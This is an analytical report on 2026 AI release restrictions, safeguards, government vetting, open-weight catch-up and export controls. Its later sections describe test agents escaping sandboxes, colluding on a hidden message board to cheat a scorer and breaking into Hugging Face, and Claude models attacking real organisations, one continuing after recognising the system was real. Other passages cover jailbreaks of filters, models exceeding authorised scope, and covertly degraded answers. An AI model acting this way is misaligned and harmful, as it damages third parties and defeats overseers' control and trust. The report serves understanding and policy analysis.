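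The UK AI Security Institute had more success against Fable 5's final safeguards. Within a few hours, its testers got answers to single harmful questions, and after about two more days they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack. Before the release, they could not reliably get it to complete a long attack. Anthropic says the safeguards are extremely difficult but not impossible to break. It expects them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and plans to update them quickly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak.

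Filters also cannot limit what someone does with stolen weights. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a "significant chance" of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. It does not believe such states are currently making this a priority.

Switching to a weaker model also only delays public access to new abilities. The weaker model is normally the latest Opus, so the public gets those abilities once an Opus model has them. Since July, biology questions that Fable 5's filters block have gone to Opus 5, which scores about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests of dangerous biology, although Anthropic has other evidence that Mythos 5 is stronger.

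In September, Anthropic used the same arrangement for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of the company's cyber tests.

### Worse answers without a warning

Anthropic did not want Fable 5 to help other companies build frontier models, for example by designing AI chips or the systems that prepare and run pre-training. At first, it handled this subject differently from others. Instead of handing such requests over to Opus 4.8, Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make its answers less useful without telling the user.

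Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage from the system card, which lists three possible methods. Anthropic could change the user's prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors, or fine-tune a small number of weights to make the model worse at this work. Steering vectors are sets of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Anthropic estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

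Anthropic's stated reason was that recent models had begun to speed up AI development, and it feared that its own model would help rivals build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It admitted that it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and enforcing the ban technically would keep Anthropic from helping the developers most willing to break it. The ban also protects Anthropic's business, which makes the safety argument harder to judge from outside.

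Willison said many AI researchers were outraged. He found the justification "pretty science-fiction" and objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* also highlighted the passage, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the measure a covert safeguard.

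The small share of traffic affected understates the problem. A researcher who received a poor answer about training a model could not know whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had weakened it. Someone whose harmless request was caught by accident would not know to complain, so Anthropic would hear about fewer of its errors. Developers might also build the bad advice into other systems.

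Secrecy would also have harmed safety testing. An outside evaluator testing how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research would have had to give it the kind of work that triggered the hidden measure. The evaluator might then have reported that the model was weaker than it was, and so underestimated the danger that worried Anthropic.

Hiding the limit had a possible advantage. A competitor whose request is openly blocked knows to rephrase it or use another company's model, whereas one that receives mediocre help may not realise anything is wrong. But this works only if people don't know about the practice, and Anthropic had described it in a public document.

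Anthropic stopped hiding the restriction within two days. According to the 11 June changelog in its system card, requests about frontier development now trigger a visible switch to an Opus model, as other blocked requests do. Rivals therefore still get less help from Fable 5.

### What the restrictions cost customers

Anthropic said in its announcement of Fable 5 that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they affected some fields much more. Most requests about biology and chemistry, including ordinary ones, went to Opus 4.8, so biologists who paid for Fable 5 could rarely use it for biology. Software that had not turned on the switch to Opus 4.8 received a refusal instead.

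Anthropic's tests suggest how much biologists may have lost. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist and Mythos 5 for 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists did better than all three teams with specialists in plant disease. Six teams provide only weak evidence, but Anthropic treated the result as its strongest single sign that the model might help someone develop a new biological weapon. The result therefore supports both giving biologists the model and restricting it.

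Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it blocked more this time because it was concerned that well-funded groups might use its models for dangerous research, and because the models had become better at real scientific work. It also wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and had not had time to make the filters more precise. A fair comparison is therefore between broad filters in June and narrower ones later, since Anthropic was not offering everyone an unfiltered model.

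Anthropic gave Opus 5 narrower cyber filters than Fable 5. It expected the new classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often, yet in its tests they caught nearly as large a share of harmful requests. Part of the reduction came from fewer false alarms on defensive work, such as repairing known flaws. Anthropic also began to let all users look for flaws in source code, the form in which people write programs, but still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run.

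This distinction favours defenders because a program's owner usually has the source code and an attacker often does not. It is less useful for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Opus 5 can help a criminal find a flaw in that code as easily as it can help a volunteer, although the filters should still stop it from writing an exploit. Anthropic accepted this risk so that programmers could fix more of their own mistakes. The evidence that little protection was lost comes from Anthropic's own sample of requests, some of them judged by a language model, so an independent test would be valuable.

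Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for a version of Opus 5 with fewer restrictions. This helps large, established defenders more than people who have trouble proving who they are. Users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also lose some privacy, because Anthropic keeps all traffic to those models for 30 days to detect attacks spread over many requests. This rule does not apply to general users of Opus 5.

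Even visible safeguards complicate measurement. When Anthropic ran a coding test called Frontier-Bench on Fable 5 and Opus 5, Opus 4.8 took over whenever a safeguard blocked a request, so the scores reflect a combination of models. Customers can use those scores to judge what the product can do, but estimating how dangerous the weights would be if stolen requires results without safeguards, which outsiders can obtain only if the company gives them access.

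### GPT-6 Astra with and without its filters

OpenAI also offers different levels of access to a single model. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, after classifying it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) explains that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. OpenAI plans to expand this access through its Daybreak programme.

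The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Astra entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims by tampering with software or services they depend on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task's limits. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

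The results confirm that Astra still has the abilities that its public version refuses to use. They do not show how often the public version would attack anyone, because its filters might stop an attack. The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret, because completing an attack requires both a tendency to start one and the skill to finish it. GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried less often, failed more often, or both.

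Screening customers and their requests would not prevent the attacks, because nobody requested them. A safeguard has to monitor what the model does throughout the task. Testers with access to Astra's full cyber abilities need other protections, such as a sandbox that the model cannot escape.

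## Delayed and restricted release

A developer that does not trust its filters can withhold a dangerous model for a while, or release it first to people who will use it for defence. As with slower development, the delay reduces risk only if people use it to prepare. Programmers can repair the software flaws the model would find, researchers can study how people might abuse it, and the developer can improve its filters. The delay's value depends on how much of this work is finished before the model, or a rival's equivalent, reaches the public.

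### GPT-2

OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in 2019. In February it announced the model but published only a small version. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes the company's reason, "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Some AI researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review. In May OpenAI adopted what it called a staged release and began publishing larger versions one at a time. The last column of the table gives the credibility score, out of 10, that each version's text received in a Cornell University survey.

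| Release in 2019 | Weights | Credibility |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The full GPT-2 model was only slightly more convincing than the version before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. If the detector also wrongly flagged 5 percent of human writing, and one text in 100 came from the model, then among 10,000 texts it would flag 95 of the model's 100 and 495 of the 9,900 written by people. Only 16 percent of the flagged texts would be the model's.

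By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model more than five times as large. Nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, and some developers, including Hugging Face, had followed OpenAI's example by holding back their largest versions. By November, however, others had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI published its final version that month, partly to complete a test of the release process.

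OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this doesn't show that delaying GPT-2's release prevented misuse. The model may have been too unreliable to be worth misusing, and OpenAI expected more misuse once models became more coherent. Distinguishing the two explanations would require comparing GPT-2 with a similar model released all at once.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

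Anthropic had a more specific use for the delay when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It did not plan to offer the model to the public, but under Project Glasswing it gave access to organisations that could repair important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the general-purpose model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video program FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

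Eleven partners joined at the start, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). It estimated that, for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary because it gave the software industry time to prepare.

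By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). With Mythos, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. This is useful evidence because the same organisation examined much the same program with both models, although it may have put more effort into the second search. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and finds it strange that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched.

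### Finding flaws and repairing them

Repair takes longer because it involves several groups. For open-source software, a security firm usually reproduces each flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a report. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to write a patch, and users have to install it. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, but that average presumably covers only flaws that had already been patched.

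Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the project's open-source figures for May. Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

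The share with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled because reports arrived faster than maintainers could handle them. Claude had also produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws by November, most of which nobody had checked. The flaws were there before Claude found them, but a file describing thousands of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a thief. Quartz reports that Mythos first became known through draft documents left in a publicly accessible data store on Anthropic's website.

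The figures are imprecise. They cover flaws found by any Claude model, not only Mythos, and leave out the partners' own products. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicate reports in November. Anthropic may also have missed patches that maintainers released quietly, but it counts a flaw as patched once a fix exists, even if few users have installed it.

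### An example of what a delay achieves

Suppose owners repair half of the remaining weak systems every three months. The share still exposed after t months is

E = (1/2)^(t/h),

where h is the number of months needed to halve the remainder. With h equal to 3, about 40 percent of the systems are still exposed after four months and 20 percent after seven. The table shows how the result changes when repair is slower.

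| Time to repair half of the remainder | Exposed after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 63% | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 6 months | 79% | 63% | 45% | 25% |
| 12 months | 89% | 79% | 67% | 50% |
| No repair possible | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Speeding up repair can reduce exposure more than extending the delay. A two-month delay at the fastest repair rate leaves fewer systems exposed than a seven-month delay at the twelve-month rate.

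Glasswing's open-source figures suggest that maintainers patch flaws slowly. They produced 532 more patches between May and November. Even if all of them fixed flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have dealt with only 35 percent of that backlog in 5.4 months. At that rate, halving it would take about eight and a half months. The true rate could be slower, because some of the patches must have fixed flaws reported later, or faster, because the backlog includes false alarms and duplicates and some patches went unrecorded.

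Installing a patch takes further time. If writing and installing each have a halving time of three months, and an owner cannot install a patch before a maintainer has written it, the share still exposed is

E = (1 + λt)e^(−λt), with λ = (ln 2)/3.

That gives 76 percent after four months and 52 percent after seven. Some owners never install updates. If they run 10 percent of the systems, 28 percent remain exposed after seven months even at the original three-month rate, and no delay can bring the figure below 10 percent.

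A delay helps much less where no fix exists, as with some biological threats. Nobody can stockpile a vaccine made for a pathogen that an attacker has not yet designed. Governments could use the time to improve the screening of DNA orders or the ventilation of buildings, but this would probably take years and would give only partial protection. A few months' delay would therefore mostly postpone the danger, which is a reason to prefer lasting limits for biology, such as leaving the most dangerous material out of training.

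### The defenders' head start

Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. Its own products also shortened the partners' head start. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though with filters against hacking. Opus 5, which finds flaws about as often as Mythos 5, followed on 24 July, three and a half months after the announcement, with narrower filters.

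If the share of weak systems still exposed halved every three months, 44 percent would have been exposed when Opus 5 came out, or 75 percent if it halved every eight and a half months. A comparable open-weight model would end the head start, because users could remove its protections, and open-weight models trail the leading models by only months.

On 6 October Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. Security professionals outside the original partnership can now apply to use Mythos 5.1.

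The head start's effect on safety is hard to measure. Owners might have fixed some of the flaws without Mythos. Customers using Opus 4.7, a public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mainly because they were repairing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Researchers could compare attacks on the two large groups of partners that Anthropic admitted in April and June, but the groups differed from the start because Anthropic chose the first for the importance of its software, and many repairs by one group also protected the other. The absence of a major attack would not show that the head start helped, because attackers may have lacked a comparable model anyway.

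### Government vetting

President Trump signed an executive order on the vetting of AI models on 2 June. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks developers to let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release, but does not require them to. According to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that it could weaken America's technological advantage.

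The agencies first assess whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If it qualifies, the developer and the government jointly choose "trusted partners" to receive it early, according to California Insider. The order also includes a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. This coordination matters because a month leaves little time for patching. Even if the number of weak systems halved every three months, 79 percent would still be exposed after 30 days.

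Ten days after signing the order, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had already released. The ban covered even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the danger.

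The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the suspension deprived defenders of Mythos 5 while barely limiting what attackers could do. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

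Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models returned on 1 July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

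Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to discover. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on the first measure. Officials and companies would still disagree under an agreed scale, but they would be discussing the same questions.

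OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went through a milder process. On 26 June the company released it only to a "small group of trusted partners" approved by the administration, according to the Associated Press (2026). OpenAI itself said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation, which may mean less than formal approval. The administration agreed to a broad launch on 8 July, and Notebookcheck confirms that general access began that month. Twelve days may be enough to test a model's safeguards, but not to repair much software. OpenAI objected that the process kept the best tools from defenders and ordinary users, and said it should not become the long-term default.

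### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI wanted stronger protections before releasing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed* (2026).

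Outsiders can do less to prepare for a model that tends to exceed its instructions. A bank can repair its software before criminals get a new hacking tool, but it cannot correct the model's tendency. OpenAI has to do most of that work, through better training, monitoring and confinement. Giving the model to trusted partners first would not solve the problem either, because the model could exceed its instructions even if nobody misused it.

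Cancelling a release also leaves the company with the underlying model. OpenAI could train it further, use it for internal research or base a later product on it, so the model could still do harm before any release.

### Who gets early access

Early access gives the chosen companies an advantage over their competitors. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, while many of their rivals had to wait. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (2026), by the lawyers Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, warns that the government's 30-day review could also delay other businesses' access to new abilities.

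Supporters can answer that a repair to Linux or a popular browser protects everyone who uses it, including the partners' competitors. This is convincing for shared software but not for private benefits. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which didn't benefit customers of other banks. Expanding the programme reduces the unfairness, but only about 200 organisations had been admitted by June, and Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools.

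Restricted access also makes a company's claims hard to check. Schneier objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. The security company VulnCheck examined the public record soon after the launch and found only 27 fixed flaws listed, although Anthropic claimed 88 published advisories.

Anthropic can't publish the details of an unrepaired flaw without helping attackers. It partly solves this by keeping a public ledger of hashes, short codes computed from the full description of each flaw. Once Anthropic publishes a description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text has not changed. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries. Outsiders can use it to check when Anthropic recorded a flaw, but they can't judge whether the flaw is real or serious until they see the description. Independent testers with access to the model can provide some of the missing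 evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

The hardest objection to answer is that someone has to decide whom to trust, as Anthropic did under Glasswing. The European Commission confirmed an agreement on access to Mythos only on 1 June, according to PPC Land (2026), almost eight weeks after the launch. The government's later ban on foreign users made no exception for allies, even though attackers can exploit the same software in any country.

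Government involvement can make the choice more accountable, but the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it has not. The executive order says it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". After the suspension of Fable 5, however, a developer could reasonably fear the consequences of refusing a voluntary request. The administration reportedly finished its vetting framework in August but did not publish it. The Center warns that a president could use secret rules to favour a political ally or a company his family had invested in. It also notes that the administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over military contracts.

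Even so, the Center accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to require public disclosure, let companies challenge restrictions in court and possibly give itself the power to overturn them. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. These safeguards would help most against long or repeated restrictions, since a court may not rule before a 30-day delay ends.

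## Evidence that risk moves to other developers and into the laboratory

Withholding a model keeps its abilities from the public only until another developer offers something similar. Researchers have measured how long this takes for open-weight models. They know much less about whether limits on one developer make its rivals catch up faster. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, when limits on release have no effect.

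### How far open-weight models are behind

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed models between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it measured the lag from the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

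Four months is probably a low estimate of the lag, because Epoch AI used a lenient standard for catching up. To account for measurement error, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer lag. It was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement.

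In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured the lag in hacking ability alone. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, the hardest of which usually require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro did as well as one released five months before it.

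AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck because it can't follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The networks had no active defenders, so the tests don't show how well the models would do against a well-protected company.

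The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models AISI had matched it with on the short tasks. But CAISI (2026) rated its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, gives a newer estimate that puts GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, six to seven months behind on hacking.

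| Source | Ability | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
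| Epoch AI | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |

These estimates show no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag fell while Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, and the July and October figures for hacking come from different sets of tests.

Some known errors make the lag look too short. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily to public tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Closed developers also do not always release their strongest models, so open-weight models are further behind what exists inside the companies than behind what they sell. Other errors may exaggerate the lag. In private tests, testers often run open-weight models through outside services that may not run them at full quality. AISI also made no special effort to get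 the best performance out of the open-weight models, which could have made them look further behind.

A lag measured this way shows the age of the model that open developers have matched, but it doesn't predict when they will match the newest one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in June, matching a closed model 3.4 months older. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 by then. AISI also warns that its result does not predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI has seen. If Epoch AI's October estimate counts back from Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 in August, GLM-5.3 had reached only the level of models from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

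An ability may also be cheaper to use by the time it reaches open-weight models. For hacking tasks that Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's safeguards were little obstacle, because it refused tasks only occasionally and AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Cheap access to these abilities is already a problem. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users in an update. Restricting closed models would not have prevented this, though a faster update would have shortened the time users were at risk.

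### Copying a model through its outputs

Rivals may catch up partly through distillation, which means training their own models on a restricted model's answers. Limiting release reduces the number of people who can collect those answers, and filters block some of the dangerous ones. A company can therefore slow copying without withholding the model completely.

Little direct evidence shows how much copying contributes to the spread of hacking skills. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 set a record for open-weight models but remained far behind the leading American models at writing exploits. Its safeguards did not block exploit development or attacks.

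The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Filters on closed models may block complete exploits, so a model trained on their outputs sees few examples to learn from. If so, those filters also slow the spread of hacking skills to models without filters. But K3 might have been weaker on the hardest tasks even without distillation, since models that are weaker overall usually fall furthest behind on those tasks.

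Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 by giving GLM-5.2's base model more post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Such training could use another model's answers or the developer's own tasks and rewards. If accurate, Z.ai's statement shows only that large gains were possible without a new pre-training run. To identify copying, investigators would need evidence such as unusual bulk requests in the logs of a company with a closed model, or distinctive errors that its model shares with GLM-5.3.

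### Export controls as a one-sided compute limit

American export controls on AI chips limit compute for Chinese developers but not for American ones. The controls partly test what developers do when they have strong reasons to get around a compute limit.

The leading Chinese models seem to use much less training compute than leading American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, though it calls that figure speculative. If those estimates are right, GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute but scored only 1.8 points higher on the Capabilities Index (150.0 compared with 148.2).

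DeepSeek's models also improved without a large increase in training compute. V3.2 (December 2025) was trained with about a quarter more compute than V3 (December 2024), and the score rose from 133 to 146. V3.2 can reason step by step before answering, so much of this gain probably came from post-training and from extra compute during use.

The capability equation from Ho and colleagues gives a rough estimate of what an elevenfold difference in compute is worth. If both developers used equally good methods, the one with more compute would be ahead by

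0.168 × ln(11.4) ≈ 0.41 units,

or about nine months at the frontier's recent pace of 0.55 units a year. The measured general lag is four to six months. This suggests that Chinese developers have made up for part of the missing compute, although the factor of 0.168 comes from only three families of models and could be far off.

Export controls may not explain all of the difference in compute. Training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the same as the Chinese models, even though export controls don't limit how many advanced chips OpenAI can buy. Some developers choose to train smaller models, which are cheaper to run.

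Supporters of the controls say the restrictions have given the United States time. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On this view, Chinese developers can copy methods and answers but can't easily replace the chips needed to train and run the largest models.

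Bessent's comments also contain some evidence that controls encourage substitutes. He said Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry. If Chinese companies decline chips the United States is willing to sell, a dispute over supply has probably become a lasting effort to do without American chips. But China might have made that effort without the controls, and Bessent, who was defending the policy, gave no figures for either claim.

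Chinese developers can also get restricted chips illegally. Business Today reports that in November President Trump ordered action against companies suspected of transferring advanced Nvidia chips to China, his third such order of 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly opposed the crackdown. A third order suggests that the first two did not stop the trade, but it doesn't show how many chips reached China. The United States and its partners also agreed to strengthen safeguards against such transfers, which could make it harder to route chips through other countries.

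A Chinese company can train a model without moving any chips by renting them in a data centre abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent overseas. Four days later Bessent said that the government had curtailed remote access, but it was too soon to observe any effect on Chinese models.

Ending overseas chip rental could make Chinese training harder to monitor. The owner of a rented chip can record who uses it, and an allied government can demand those records. The government can't do this for chips that are smuggled, or made and installed in China. If a rental ban moved training to those chips, developers would have less compute at first, but outsiders would know less about how they used it.

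The controls could delay Chinese AI now but make China more independent later. The delay may matter more if dangerous systems are only a few years away. If they are further off, a separate Chinese supply chain could matter more, partly because governments could no longer track most chips through a few manufacturers, which would make an international compute cap harder to enforce.

### The Hugging Face incident

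In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models by giving AI agents software to break into. It put the agents in separate sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet, communicated without permission and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

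Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and spent a total of six days working at OpenAI. They describe the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

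The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and passwords. They also gained full control of a group of computers at OpenAI. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

The immediate cause was that many agents could not solve their tasks honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for other ways to get credit. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed the automatic scorer would reject it. They most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it, but the attack did not improve their scores.

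OpenAI also found that similar cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced it. Some agents still refused to take part because they recognised the attack was wrong.

OpenAI had not given the test agents the protections in its customers' versions. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT setup reduced the model's tendency to compromise computer systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both findings come from OpenAI alone, because METR and Redwood did not examine the safeguards.

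An OpenAI team had already seen message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Poor communication within the company therefore contributed to the harm, along with the agents' ability and their tendency to cheat.

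### Other incidents during testing and training

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but even a rare failure is likely to happen several times across so many tests.

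The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The models were looking for information hidden in fictional companies and attacked real ones instead.

Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued even after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic had tried to reduce this model's hacking skills, but the attacks needed only basic ones. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model also broke into a company's system, but stopped once it concluded that its target was real. The three situations differed, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

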